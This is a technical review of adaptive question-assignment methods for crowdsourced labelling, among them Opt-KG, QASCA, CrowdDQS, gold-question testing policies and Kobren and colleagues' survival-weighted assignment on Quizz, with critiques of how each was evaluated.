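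A program could find the exact solution by working backwards from the last answer the budget allows, computing the best choice for every possible pattern of answers at each stage. But the number of patterns grows so fast with the budget that this is infeasible for real jobs. Chen and colleagues' practical alternative, the optimistic knowledge gradient (Opt-KG), scores each question by its best possible outcome instead of its average one. In the table, the tied question still comes first, with a score of 3/16, but the other two now have an order as well, with 1/8 for the question with one answer and 1/16 for the question with two matching answers.

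The score is always above zero and shrinks towards zero as a question collects answers. A neglected question therefore eventually reaches the top, so every question keeps getting answers as long as the budget lasts. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that with an unlimited budget all the labels become correct, provided no question splits the crowd exactly in half. They acknowledge that this is a minimal guarantee, since random assignment would also eventually produce correct labels. Scoring each question by its worst outcome gets stuck, just as scoring by the average does.

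The evidence that Opt-KG works on small budgets is experimental. Chen and colleagues tested it on 800 sentence pairs, each with answers from ten workers on whether the second sentence follows from the first. When Opt-KG also modelled each worker's reliability and could choose whom to ask, it reached 92.05% accuracy after four answers per question, or 40% of those available. Accuracy then fell slightly, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the fixed collection leaving fewer combinations of question and worker to choose from. When worker reliability was not modelled, a rule based on the Gittins index, a classic solution to bandit problems with no fixed end, did slightly better than Opt-KG, but took 131 seconds of computing time to allocate 8,000 answers, compared with 5.5 seconds for Opt-KG.

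QASCA's random draws help it here. With hundreds of questions to choose from, the four with the largest benefits will nearly always be ones that happened to get favourable draws. QASCA therefore ranks questions by something close to their best outcome, as Opt-KG does by design, so it should not get stuck as the averaged rule does.

The two methods still treat questions with tied answers differently. In QASCA's model, a question with five yes and five no answers from equally skilled workers has a posterior of 0.5, and another answer is worth as much as it would be for a question nobody has answered. In Chen and colleagues' model, a long tie is evidence that the crowd is divided, so another answer is worth less. A question's score falls from 0.25 with no answers to 0.19 after a 1–1 tie and 0.16 after a 2–2 tie. In a simulation with 21 questions and an average of five answers each, Opt-KG collected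 fewer answers for the most evenly divided questions than for moderately difficult ones. The exactly even question received the most answers only when the budget rose to 50 answers per question.

### When the requester cares about one label

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A shop looking for duplicate products may have thousands of pairs that differ and only a few that match, and it wants to find the matches. F-score suits this kind of job. It combines precision (how many reported matches are real) with recall (how many real matches the program reports):

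F-score = 1/(α/precision + (1 − α)/recall)

The requester sets α between 0 and 1. At 0.5 precision and recall count equally, and higher values give more weight to precision.

With F-score, the likeliest label is not always the best one to return. Zheng and colleagues show this with two questions, where the probability of a match is 0.35 for one and 0.55 for the other, and α is 0.5. Returning the likelier label for each means reporting only the second pair. There are two ways for this to score above zero:

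- Both pairs match, with probability 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925. The program has found one match of two, for an F-score of 2/3.
- Only the second pair matches, with probability 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, for an F-score of 1.

The expected F-score is 0.1925 × 2/3 + 0.3575 = 48.58%. Reporting both pairs as matches raises it to 53.58%, although the first pair is probably not a match. The program can then score above zero when the first pair is the only real match, which outweighs the possible loss of precision.

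The best label for one question also depends on the other questions. If the second pair's probability is 0.9 instead of 0.55, the program should report only that pair, even though the first pair's probability is still 0.35. Reporting only the second pair now gives the program a good chance of a perfect score, and reporting the first pair too would lower that chance.

Computing the expected F-score exactly is slow, so QASCA uses an approximation that divides the expected numerator by the expected denominator. Write *p* for a question's probability of having the target label. Then:

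approximate F-score = (sum of *p* over reported questions)/(α × number of reported questions + (1 − α) × sum of *p* over all questions)

In simulations with 1,000 questions the approximation was off by no more than 0.01 percentage points on average.

Reporting the target label for one more question adds *p* to the top of this fraction and α to the bottom, which raises the fraction only if *p*/α is larger than its current value. The program therefore uses one threshold for all questions, and reports the target label when *p* is at least α times the best achievable F-score. The threshold and the best F-score depend on each other, so neither can be computed first.

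It gets round this by repeating the calculation. In the example with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.9, the program starts with an F-score of zero, which makes the threshold zero, so it reports both pairs. The fraction comes to 0.77. Half of that, 0.385, is the new threshold, and the first pair falls below it. Reporting only the second pair gives 0.8 and a threshold of 0.4, which leaves the selection unchanged, so the program stops. The procedure always ends at the best value of the approximate F-score. With 2,000 questions it took at most about 15 rounds.

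Choosing which questions to ask is harder for F-score than for accuracy because the benefits of individual questions no longer add up. A new answer to one question can move the threshold for all of them. QASCA therefore adds a second loop around the first. It starts with an estimate of the achievable F-score, sets the threshold from that estimate, finds the *k* questions that would give the highest F-score at that threshold, and uses the result as the next estimate. The estimate rises each time until it reaches the optimum for the predicted matrix. With 10,000 questions, the whole calculation took less than 0.3 seconds.

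The choice of measure can change which questions a worker gets. If the requester in the six-question example wants F-score with α = 0.75, which favours precision, QASCA gives the worker A and B instead of B and C. With the same random draws, A and B lead to a predicted F-score of 0.832, compared with 0.826 for B and C. If the worker confirmed A, an already likely target label would become almost certain, which would improve precision but add little to accuracy.

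### The test on Mechanical Turk

Zheng and colleagues tested QASCA on the same five jobs they used to compare worker models: films, tweet sentiment, products, positive tweets and negative tweets. The product job had 2,000 questions and the others had 1,000 each. They used accuracy to score films and tweet sentiment, and F-score for the other three, with α set to 0.5 for products, 0.75 for positive tweets and 0.25 for negative tweets.

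The experiments compared QASCA with random assignment and four adaptive rules. CDAS chose at random among questions it had not yet closed, and AskIt! chose the most uncertain ones. ExpLoss chose the questions whose current label was most likely to be wrong. Like QASCA, MaxMargin chose the questions with the highest expected improvement, but it did not consider which worker would answer.

All six systems ran at once on the same workers. When a worker arrived, each system picked four questions, and the worker received all 24 in random order. This meant that no system could get better workers by luck or by running at a better time of day. Each system paid for three answers per question on average, at $15 per 1,000 questions. About 100 workers took part in each job, except for the products job, which had 193.

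| Job | Random | CDAS | AskIt! | MaxMargin | ExpLoss | QASCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (accuracy) | 86.40% | 90.20% | 87.90% | 88.00% | 87.30% | 98.30% |
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 72.20% | 73.80% | 72.20% | 73.30% | 72.90% | 84.60% |
| Products (F-score) | 71.07% | 73.75% | 71.78% | 72.02% | 71.36% | 85.96% |
| Positive tweets (F-score) | 80.85% | 81.58% | 81.95% | 83.92% | 82.43% | 95.70% |
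| Negative tweets (F-score) | 74.73% | 75.68% | 73.16% | 75.96% | 73.38% | 86.65% |

QASCA beat the next best system by 8.1 to 12.2 points, and random assignment by 11.9 to 14.9. The systems performed similarly at first, but QASCA pulled ahead as more answers came in. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because its estimates of worker skill improved with more data.

The table shows the quality each system achieved for the same money. Zheng and colleagues also plotted each system's quality against the number of HITs completed. The curves show how early QASCA reached the other systems' final scores, but the researchers did not calculate how much money this saved.

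### Better choices or better counting?

The other four adaptive rules hardly improved on random assignment. Their largest gain was 3.8 points, and two of them did worse than random on negative tweets. Zheng and colleagues attribute QASCA's large lead over them mainly to its taking the requester's measure of quality into account. This cannot explain its lead on the films and sentiment jobs, where the measure was plain accuracy.

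QASCA's score of 98.3% on films is especially hard to attribute to its choice of questions. AskIt!, which ranks questions by uncertainty, scored 87.9%, and ExpLoss, which ranks them by the chance of a wrong label, scored 87.3%. When there are two labels, these two rankings are identical. QASCA's benefit also falls steadily as the posterior rises, so if a single accuracy figure describes the worker well, as it did for films, QASCA would rank the questions in nearly the same order, apart from random variation in its sampling. Knowing the worker's accuracy does not change that order. QASCA also cannot turn a poor worker away, since everyone who arrives gets four questions.

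The systems probably asked different questions and obtained different labels because they combined answers in different ways. If they had all computed uncertainty from the same posteriors, their questions and labels should have been similar. A system that weights answers by skill identifies more accurately which questions are still uncertain, and it also gets more labels right from the same answers at the end. The difference can be large, as in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of worker models, where the confusion matrix alone added eight or nine points on sentiment and products.

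Zheng and colleagues made one part of the comparison equal by giving every system QASCA's threshold for F-score. Averaged over the run, this threshold had raised the other systems' F-scores by 10 to 14 points on negative tweets and by 1 to 5 points on the other two jobs. They also say they used confusion matrices in their later experiments, but they do not say whether the other five systems used them too or combined answers in their original ways.

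A later paper by some of the same researchers suggests that the systems may have kept their original inference methods. In *A Crowdsourcing Framework for Collecting Tabular Data*, Shan, Mamoulis and colleagues (2018) tested AskIt! with majority vote and blamed CDAS's weak final results on its simple inference. However, their results also show that a more elaborate method isn't always more accurate. With five answers per question about celebrities, majority vote got 5.7% of labels wrong and Dawid and Skene's method 6.2%. With four answers per question about restaurant reviews, the error rates were 20.0% and 24.6%.

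Measuring the effect of question choice alone requires every assignment rule to use the same inference method. Shan and colleagues made this comparison with T-Crowd, their system for filling in tables that mix categories with numbers. Random and round-robin assignment improved results slowly. Choosing the most uncertain entry quickly reduced errors in the numbers but neglected the categories, while choosing the entry whose answer was expected to provide the most information improved both. Question choice therefore mattered even with the same inference, at least for mixed data, but the comparison did not include QASCA. The simplest check for QASCA would have been to apply its inference method to the answers already collected through random assignment.

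Another part of the lead comes from using random assignment as the baseline. Suppose that the film workers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, and that the random system used majority vote. Its accuracy of 86.4% would then mean that workers were right about 82% of the time. With such workers, round-robin assignment would have reached about 91%, and stopping work on each question once one answer led by two votes would have reached about 95% with slightly fewer than three answers per question. On these assumptions, nearly five of the twelve points between random assignment and QASCA come from spreading answers evenly, and another four from not asking about settled questions. Only the last three points would require something more, such as giving better workers more weight.

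The calculation is rough, and it doesn't explain why all four of the other adaptive systems scored below the 91% that simple rotation should have achieved. Some film pairs may have misled most workers, so that their mistakes were not independent, or the other systems may have used poor estimates of uncertainty. In either case, the experiment is good evidence for QASCA as a whole but much weaker evidence for its rule for choosing questions.

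### Later tests and criticisms

*A Novel Strategy for Active Task Assignment in Crowd Labeling* (Hu and Zhang, 2018) compared six assignment strategies, using the same worker model for each. One strategy, which Hu and Zhang call Bayesian approximation, is their version of QASCA's rule. The others were round-robin assignment, choosing the most uncertain question, Opt-KG, expected error reduction, and their own strategy.

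Their main objection to QASCA is that it holds its estimates of worker skill fixed while predicting the effect of an answer. An answer also changes the estimate of the worker's skill, and therefore the estimates for the other questions that worker has answered. Expected error reduction accounts for this by rerunning the full inference for every possible next answer, which is very slow. With 60 questions and 20 workers, it took 431 milliseconds per choice, compared with 16 for the QASCA-style rule and 5.6 for Hu and Zhang's.

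Hu and Zhang also describe a problem with programs that can choose the worker as well as the question. Such programs usually start with a fairly high estimate of each worker's reliability. The program therefore treats the first worker's first answer as probably correct, raises its estimate of that worker's reliability, and sends the same worker the next unanswered question. It may collect one person's answers to every question, and then favour other workers who agree with that person. Their remedy is to stay with one question early in the job until its label is reasonably certain, and to score possible assignments by their best outcome, as Opt-KG does. QASCA is less prone to this problem on Mechanical Turk, where workers decide when to turn up.

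In simulations with 500 questions and ten workers, Hu and Zhang's strategy reached high accuracy with fewer answers than any of the other strategies. When each worker had a single accuracy figure, it reached 95% accuracy with half as many answers as the expected error reduction strategy. On four sets of real Mechanical Turk questions, it clearly outperformed round-robin assignment, uncertainty and the QASCA-style rule, but its advantage over Opt-KG and expected error reduction was sometimes small.

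These results do not settle how good QASCA is. Hu and Zhang's version averages over the possible answers, so it has the weakness that Chen and colleagues identified, which QASCA's random draws would help it avoid. Their version also chooses its workers, which QASCA cannot do. No worker in the real data had answered every question, so Hu and Zhang filled the gaps with answers simulated from confusion matrices, which is how their worker model assumes people behave.

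Another criticism, made in *Quality-Assured Synchronized Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, is that methods that pick the top *k* questions for each arriving worker fix the number of answers per question in advance. In the paper's example, one question has reached its limit while its answers still conflict, so the next worker has to answer another question that needs less help. The paper instead assigns all waiting workers together, in batches, to finish as many questions as possible. Finding the best batch is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves large cases exactly in a reasonable time, so the paper uses approximations.

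The criticism is only partly fair to QASCA, which fixes the total number of answers but not the number for each question. In the Mechanical Turk test, questions received three answers on average, but one could receive a single answer while another received eight. QASCA has no way to stop when the labels are good enough. It collects answers until the budget is spent and then returns its labels, even if some are still uncertain.

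In an additional experiment by Zheng and colleagues, workers looked at 500 company logos and named the country where each company was founded, with "USA" as the target label. QASCA reached an F-score of 90% after 200 of the 300 HITs, with about two answers per question, but continued through the other 100. A requester who was happy with 90% could have saved a third of the money. QASCA already computes the expected quality of its labels at every step, so it could stop when that figure reaches a target. However, the figure depends on estimates of worker skill, and if those are too optimistic, QASCA will stop too soon.

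## Testing workers, blocking them and choosing at the last moment: CrowdDQS

QASCA estimates each worker's skill but never tests anyone, and it gives more questions to every worker who asks, regardless of skill. *CrowdDQS* (Khan and Garcia-Molina, 2017) describes a system that can test workers with gold questions and block those it rates as poor. Like QASCA, the system ran on Mechanical Turk.

CrowdDQS posts all the questions in one batch and decides at the last moment which of them a worker will see, using the answers that have arrived by then. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this choice greedy. The program picks the question whose confidence score would rise most if this worker answered it, which is a form of expected gain. Unlike under Khetan and Oh's scheme, workers do not have to wait for one round to finish before the next begins, because the whole job is open from the start.

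### What a gold question adds

CrowdDQS can also assign a gold question when it estimates that this would be more useful than a new vote. A gold question adds no vote to the requester's labels, but it gives clearer evidence of the worker's skill. Suppose half the workers are right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and the other half guess. If a newcomer gets a gold question wrong, the chance that they are a good worker falls from 50% to 17%. If they instead disagree with a label that has a 75% posterior probability of being correct, the chance falls only to 38%, because the label itself may be wrong.

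Learning more about a worker's skill changes the weight of every answer that worker has given or will give. A gold question is therefore most useful when the worker has answered many questions, or is likely to, and the program's estimate of their skill is still uncertain.

CrowdDQS also estimates how skill varies across the whole crowd, which helps it judge workers who have answered few questions. If a worker gets only one of three gold questions right, the chance that they are guessing is 93% when half the crowd guesses. When only a fifth of the crowd guesses, the chance is 78%, so blocking the worker is more likely to be a mistake.

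### Up to six times fewer answers

Khan and Garcia-Molina ran CrowdDQS live with more than 1,000 workers and found that it needed up to six times fewer votes than standard approaches. Hettiachchi and colleagues identify the baseline as round-robin assignment with majority vote. Khan's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic strategies for crowdsourced data management* (2017), also reports an up to sixfold reduction in labelling cost.

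"Up to" describes the best result, which may be far from typical. The ratio also depends on the accuracy the requester wants. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, stopping early halved the number of answers at about 95% accuracy but cut it to less than a third at 97%. If the vote count leaves out gold questions, which the requester also pays for, a sixfold drop in votes reduces the cost by less than sixfold.

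The comparison also changed several things at once. CrowdDQS chose questions differently from the baseline, took workers' skill into account and blocked poor workers. The crowd in which half the workers guess shows how much the last two can do without any adaptive choice of questions:

| Method | Answers per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all workers | 15 | 95.0% |
| Votes weighted by known skill, all workers | 7 | 95.7% |
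| Majority vote, guessers blocked | 3 | 97.2% |
| Guessers blocked, stopping when two workers agree | about 2.2 | 97.2% |

The full saving here is nearly sevenfold, but blocking alone gives a fivefold saving, which round-robin assignment with the same blocking could also have achieved. A real crowd may be less extreme, and the table leaves out the cost of finding out who is guessing. It still shows that a sixfold saving could come mostly from removing bad workers. As with QASCA, testing question choice alone would require a baseline with the same inference method, and in this case the same blocking too.

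### Deciding how much to test

Requesters need gold questions to identify workers who guess, and most mix in a fixed share. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) gives the usual share as 10–30%. CrowdFlower, then a major labelling platform, recommended one gold question on each page of five, with a default minimum accuracy of 80%. The paper also describes three research projects that used crowd workers to label the same kind of data. The projects used gold shares of 13%, 20% and 30%, and removed workers whose accuracy fell below 67%, 80% and 85% respectively. None explained how to calculate these settings.

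Liu, Ihler and Steyvers (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, describe how, when each worker will answer only a limited number of questions, using more of them as tests gives a better estimate of the worker's skill but leaves fewer for the work itself. A requester who uses a fixed share of questions as tests makes no use of what they have already learned about a particular worker.

*Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) treats the choice as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action brings a reward and changes the situation for the next one. Quizz used online advertisements to recruit unpaid users for short quizzes on topics such as disease symptoms. Some questions were gold, and the others had answers the researchers wanted to find out. For each user, the program counts the gold questions answered correctly, the gold questions answered wrongly and the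 unknown questions answered so far.

Quizz measures the value of an answer in bits of information. For a question with two options and a user of accuracy *q*, the value is

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This is 1 bit for a user who is always right, 0.53 for one who is right 90% of the time and zero for one who guesses. Since *q* is unknown, the program averages the value over all possible accuracies, giving more weight to those that fit the user's record. It then subtracts one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty.

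Suppose a user has answered two gold questions correctly. The user's answer to an unknown question is then worth 0.052 bits by this formula. If the program asks a third gold question, the estimated probability of a correct answer is ¾. A correct answer would raise the value to 0.108 and a wrong one would lower it to −0.022, so the expected value is 0.076, an increase of 0.024. The program counts that increase once for every unknown question the user has already answered. If the user has answered three or more, another gold question brings a higher immediate reward than another unknown question. The full calculation also looks several steps ahead and allows for the chance that the user leaves.

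Testing a worker has an immediate reward because it reduces uncertainty, and therefore the penalty. Without the penalty, the possible rise after a correct answer and the possible fall after a wrong one would cancel out on average.

In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked through to Quizz and 4,091 of them answered at least one question. Across eight quizzes, establishing one fact with an estimated accuracy of 99% cost an average of 16 cents in advertising, ranging from 2 cents for disease symptoms to 54 cents for matching artists with songs. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also hired paid workers, some at 5 cents a question plus a bonus, whose answers were barely better than guesses. These results support Quizz as a way to recruit knowledgeable people. But no experiment compared its testing policy with a fixed share of gold questions, so the savings from the policy itself are unknown.

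### A program that can fire workers

Bragg and colleagues did make that kind of comparison. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the program has to infer the true situation without seeing it. In their model a worker is either skilled or unskilled, and may at any point start guessing instead of trying, or leave. The program chooses whether to give the worker a gold question, give them a real one, or fire them and hire a replacement.

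A correct answer to a real question earns one point. A wrong one loses *a*/(1 − *a*) points, where *a* is the accuracy the requester wants, so a worker with exactly that accuracy earns nothing on average. With a target of 75%, each mistake deducts three points. A worker who is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer, while one who is right 60% of the time loses 0.6.

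The program starts with a conventional testing policy and switches to its learned policy once it has data from enough workers to estimate the model. In simulations, the learned policy tested each worker at the start and then about once every six questions, with more tests after a wrong answer.

For a more realistic trial, Bragg and colleagues replayed stored answers from Mechanical Turk workers who had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia entries. All the correct answers were known, so any question could serve as a gold question. The target accuracy was 85%. The fixed policy gave each worker seven gold questions at the start and fired anyone who made more than one mistake.

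| Stored answers | Policy | Labels collected | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | Adaptive | 2,656 | 90.8% | 1,018.2 |
| LinWiki | Fixed test | 2,895 | 87.5% | 481.7 |
| LinWiki | No tests | 3,857 | 79.8% | −1,346.6 |
| Rajpal | Adaptive | 6,867 | 87.7% | 1,214.5 |
| Rajpal | Fixed test | 7,629 | 86.8% | 902.5 |
| Rajpal | No tests | 8,885 | 84.9% | −62.0 |
| LinTag | Adaptive | 1,253 | 79.6% | −439.5 |
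| LinTag | Fixed test | 2,842 | 78.4% | −1,251.3 |
| LinTag | No tests | 3,999 | 76.3% | −2,320.2 |

Bragg and colleagues found that the adaptive policy earned up to 111% more reward than the policies most requesters use. That figure comes from LinWiki, where accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points over the fixed test and the number of labels fell by 8%. The reward more than doubled because, at a target of 85%, each mistake reduces the reward by 5.7 points.

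The adaptive policy did not save on gold questions. The budget for each collection equalled the number of answers the no-test policy used. On LinWiki, the adaptive policy spent about 31% of this budget on tests, compared with 25% under the fixed policy. On LinTag, where few workers reached 85%, it spent more than two-thirds. It gave each worker about as many tests as before but fired workers sooner, so it had to test more newcomers.

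The benefit also depended on which workers stayed. In LinWiki, some of the least accurate workers answered many questions, so firing them early helped a lot. In the other two collections, poor workers tended to leave on their own after a few questions.

All these accuracies are for single answers. A requester who combines several answers and weights them by skill can still use a worker who is right 75% of the time, but a program that demands 85% accuracy from each worker would try to block them. The experiment therefore shows how to find accurate workers, but not how many gold questions would produce the best combined labels for a given budget.

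### When workers recognise the gold questions

Workers on a live marketplace can sometimes tell gold questions from real ones, which they could not do in the replayed data. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that gold questions from a small pool come up repeatedly, and workers flag them. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe third-party tools that pass these flags on to later workers, who can then take more care over the marked questions. Bragg and colleagues mention workers who build bots that answer the gold questions correctly and the rest at random. These bots do particular damage in a system that weights votes by skill, because their votes will count for more than an honest worker's.

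Workers find a larger pool of gold questions harder to memorise, but people usually have to write the questions by hand. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes starting with a small set and having the crowd answer more questions until each label is reliable enough to count as gold. However, if most workers make the same mistake, the wrong answer could become a gold label.

Easy questions are the cheapest to turn into gold questions, but they make poor tests. *How Many Workers to Ask?* reports that good and bad workers differ very little on easy questions but significantly on harder ones. In 2025, *Adaptive deep learning from crowds* borrowed an idea from computerised exams such as the GMAT, which choose each question according to the candidate's earlier answers. The most informative question is usually one that the candidate has a 50% chance of getting right. Unlike an examiner, though,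 a requester with unlabelled data does not already know the answers.

Gold questions also have to look like the rest of the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, answered preference comparisons. Some of the checks were real comparisons with known answers, while others contained an explicit instruction, which made them easier to spot. The real comparisons were better at identifying the people who gave accurate answers elsewhere in the task.

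### Blocking good workers by mistake

Short tests misclassify many workers. Under the fixed policy in Bragg and colleagues' experiment, a worker who is right 90% of the time has a 15% chance of failing, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of passing.

Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, calculate confidence intervals for workers' error rates and use them to decide whom to remove. A worker who misses two of four gold questions and one who misses 20 of 40 both have an observed error rate of 50%, but the 95% interval is roughly 7–93% for the first and 34–66% for the second. A requester who wants to remove only workers with error rates above 30% has good grounds to block the second but not the first.

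Waiting for that much evidence costs money, and the requester has little reason to consider the harm to the worker. Kauffman describes people with illnesses, disabilities or caring duties who depended on Mechanical Turk because they could not easily take other jobs. Requesters could also restrict their tasks to workers with a high approval rate, so having work rejected could exclude someone from other requesters' tasks. Bragg and colleagues note that a program still learning its model may fire skilled workers, who may then give the requester bad ratings.

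A requester can stop giving a worker questions without damaging the worker's record. *DynaSent* (2020), a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, removed workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and had others redo their questions. It did so by "unqualifying" them, which left their reputations intact. The paper acknowledges that some of these workers may simply have read the sentences differently, in which case blocking them removes a real minority view.

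### Running the system on a platform

Mechanical Turk had no adequate tool for choosing questions as answers came in. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, CrowdDQS, QASCA and similar systems used its external question feature instead. Workers accepted a HIT on the marketplace, but the requester's server supplied the page and could choose the question as it loaded. Hettiachchi and colleagues caution that workers may behave differently in such studies than in their regular work.

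The server has to choose each question quickly, because workers wait while it calculates. It also has to keep track of pending answers. If ten workers arrive within a few seconds and the server counts only completed answers, it may give all ten the same question. Counting each assigned question as a pending answer avoids this, but some workers leave without answering, so the server needs a time limit after which it offers the question to someone else. Khan and Garcia-Molina found that running CrowdDQS live involved many practical challenges that were not obvious in advance.

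Hettiachchi and colleagues reviewed the main platforms in 2021 and found that none offered the complex assignment methods from the research literature. Appen, which had absorbed CrowdFlower, supported gold questions, and Prolific let requesters select people by more than 100 demographic characteristics. Toloka came closest to CrowdDQS. It could update a worker's skill score automatically, block workers whose score fell too low, and vary the number of answers per question. On Toloka, a requester could get blocking and early stopping without writing much software, but choosing the question with the largest expected gain still required a separate system.

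Requesters can no longer run CrowdDQS on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Khan and Garcia-Molina used. It stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed on 30 September. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports that on 30 July Amazon also closed SageMaker Ground Truth, a service for labelling training data, and Augmented AI to new customers. Existing customers of those two services lost access to Mechanical Turk's workers when the marketplace closed, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). CrowdDQS can work without Amazon if the requester has workers who will open a page on the requester's server and a way to pay them for however many questions they answer there.

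## Keeping workers from leaving: the survival-based method of Kobren and colleagues

CrowdDQS turns some workers away, but many crowd workers leave by choice, and the questions they get may affect how soon. *Getting More for Less* (Kobren, Tan and colleagues, 2015) presents an assignment method that accounts for this risk. For each question it could show next, the method estimates the chance that the worker will answer instead of leaving, and weighs that chance against how useful the answer would be.

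Kobren and colleagues worked with the unpaid users of Google's quiz site Quizz, who could close the page at any question. These users wanted to learn something, enjoy themselves and answer questions they found easy, but answers to difficult ones were most useful to the site.

### What makes volunteers leave

In earlier experiments on the same site, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich found that users were more likely to leave after giving a wrong answer, and when they got no feedback on whether they had been right. This lack of feedback is hard to avoid when collecting new facts, because the site can mark gold questions immediately but cannot reliably mark questions whose answers are still unknown.

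They also varied what users saw during a quiz and estimated the effect of each change:

| What the site showed | Answers per user | Information per user |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer after each question | +15% | +23% |
| The user's total of correct answers | +9% | −2% |
| A score based on information contributed | +10% | +4% |
| The user's rank by percentage correct | −7% | −5% |

Showing the total number of correct answers kept people playing but slightly reduced the information the site gained, probably because it also encouraged users who knew little about the topic. A method for keeping users therefore needs to account for how useful their answers are, as well as how many they give.

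### Predicting whether a user will stay

Kobren and colleagues model the problem as a Markov decision process, which Quizz had already used to decide when to test a user. The program chooses which question to show based on what it knows about the user and the questions, and the reward is the information in the answer. The process ends if the user leaves, so the program gets nothing more from that person.

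The program needs a survival probability, which is the chance that the user answers the question shown instead of leaving. Quizz's earlier estimate depended only on the user's record so far. That was enough to choose between a gold question and an unknown one, but it gave every unknown question the same survival probability, so it could not identify which was most likely to drive the user away. Choosing among questions requires a survival model whose features (inputs) describe both the question and the user's record.

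Kobren and colleagues tried four models. Three were versions of logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a probability:

survival probability = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0.4 gives a survival probability of 60%, and a total of 2.9 gives 95%. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit records of who answered and who left in past sessions. Kobren and colleagues had 16,824 training instances.

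The fourth model used fitted-Q iteration, which learns from past records to predict which actions lead to high reward in the long run. It starts by predicting the immediate reward of each action. It then adds the best reward it predicts for the situation that followed, fits the model again to these totals, and repeats. The estimates gradually come to include later consequences, which a logistic model of the next step leaves out.

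### Weighing information against the risk of leaving

Information gain is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about a question's label. It is measured in bits, and settling a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely takes one bit. The program calculates the gain by subtracting the average entropy of the question's posterior after the answer, weighted by the probability of each possible answer, from its current entropy.

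For a question with *n* equally likely options and a user of accuracy *q* whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, Quizz's formula for two options becomes:

information gain = log₂ *n* + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1))

A user who is right 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits on a question with two options and 0.64 bits on one with four. The answer provides more information with four options because a guesser would be right only 25% of the time, rather than 50%.

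Information gain is also positive for answers that cannot change the inferred label. Suppose a yes/no question has a posterior of 90% for yes, and the next user is right 80% of the time. Even if this user says no, yes is still the more likely label at 69%, so the answer does not raise expected accuracy. Its expected information gain is still 0.10 bits. A program that ranks questions by information gain therefore does not get stuck in the way that Chen and colleagues described, where every question appears to be worth nothing. However, it can collect many bits without correcting any labels.

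Kobren and colleagues' rule multiplies the two estimates:

score = survival probability × expected information gain

The program shows the question with the highest score. Suppose question A would provide 1.0 bit of information, but there is only a 60% chance that the user will stay to answer it. Question B would provide 0.7 bits, with a 95% chance that the user will stay. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.665, so the program shows B. If the score were based only on information gain, the program would show A.

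This calculation leaves out everything the user might contribute afterwards. If a user who stays is worth another 3 bits, the expected totals are:

- A: 0.60 × (1.0 + 3) = 2.4 bits
- B: 0.95 × (0.7 + 3) = 3.5 bits

B's lead grows from 11% to 46%, because losing the user now means losing much more than one answer. Both calculations favour B here, but they can give different results. If A's survival probability were 75%, its score would rise to 0.75 and the program would show A. With the later 3 bits included, however, A would be worth 3.0 and B still 3.5. With these numbers, B is the better choice for any user who would go on to contribute more than about 0.43 bits.

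Kobren and colleagues describe a sequential problem, but the rule they deployed accounts for only the next step. It includes the chance of losing the next answer but not the loss of all the later ones, so it too often risks driving away users who could still answer many questions.

The earlier Quizz program did count later answers. At each step it multiplied the survival probability by the sum of the present gain and the predicted future gain, then repeated the calculation for the following step, up to a fixed limit. This was manageable because Quizz chose between only two kinds of question. With hundreds of individual questions, the number of possible sequences grows too quickly to check them all.

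A later system, described by Shan, Mamoulis and colleagues in *An End-to-End Deep RL Framework for Task Arrangement in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, estimated future rewards with a neural network instead. They tested it by replaying a year of records from CrowdSpring, a marketplace for design work. When optimized only for workers' preferences, the system picked the task that the worker had completed 43.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the best competing method, which considered only the immediate reward, and 15.4% for random choice. When optimized for the quality of the work, it achieved a total quality 4.3% higher than the best competitor's. These gains are small, and looking ahead may not account for all of them, since the systems also made their predictions in different ways. Shan and colleagues also gave future rewards little weight. In the version for workers, a reward one step later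 counted for 30% of an immediate one, and a reward two steps later for 9%.

### More information, but not longer visits

Kobren and colleagues' experiments involved 13,123 users, who gave 128,466 answers, just under ten each. The tests of question assignment were much smaller, with about 100 users per quiz. They compared the survival-weighted rule with a greedy rule that always chose the most uncertain question. The survival-weighted rule collected between 5.5% and 117.8% more information per user, depending on the quiz and the survival model.

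With so few users, the lower end of that range could easily be due to chance. Suppose a user gives ten answers on average and is equally likely to leave after each one. The average for a group of 100 such users would typically vary by about 10% from one group to the next, and the difference between two groups by about 13%. A gain of 5.5% is well within that variation, but a gain of 117.8% is far outside it.

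Users did not consistently answer more questions under the new rule, so Kobren and colleagues attribute the gains to a better match between users and questions rather than longer visits. This is surprising for a method designed around the risk of users leaving. If users give about the same number of answers, the total information can double only if each answer provides about twice as much on average.

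One plausible explanation is that the survival probability also measures whether the user knows the answer. Users who get questions wrong tend to leave, so a model that predicts who will leave also partly predicts which questions are too hard for which users. Multiplying by the survival probability would then steer users towards questions they can answer, even if it did little to keep them on the site.

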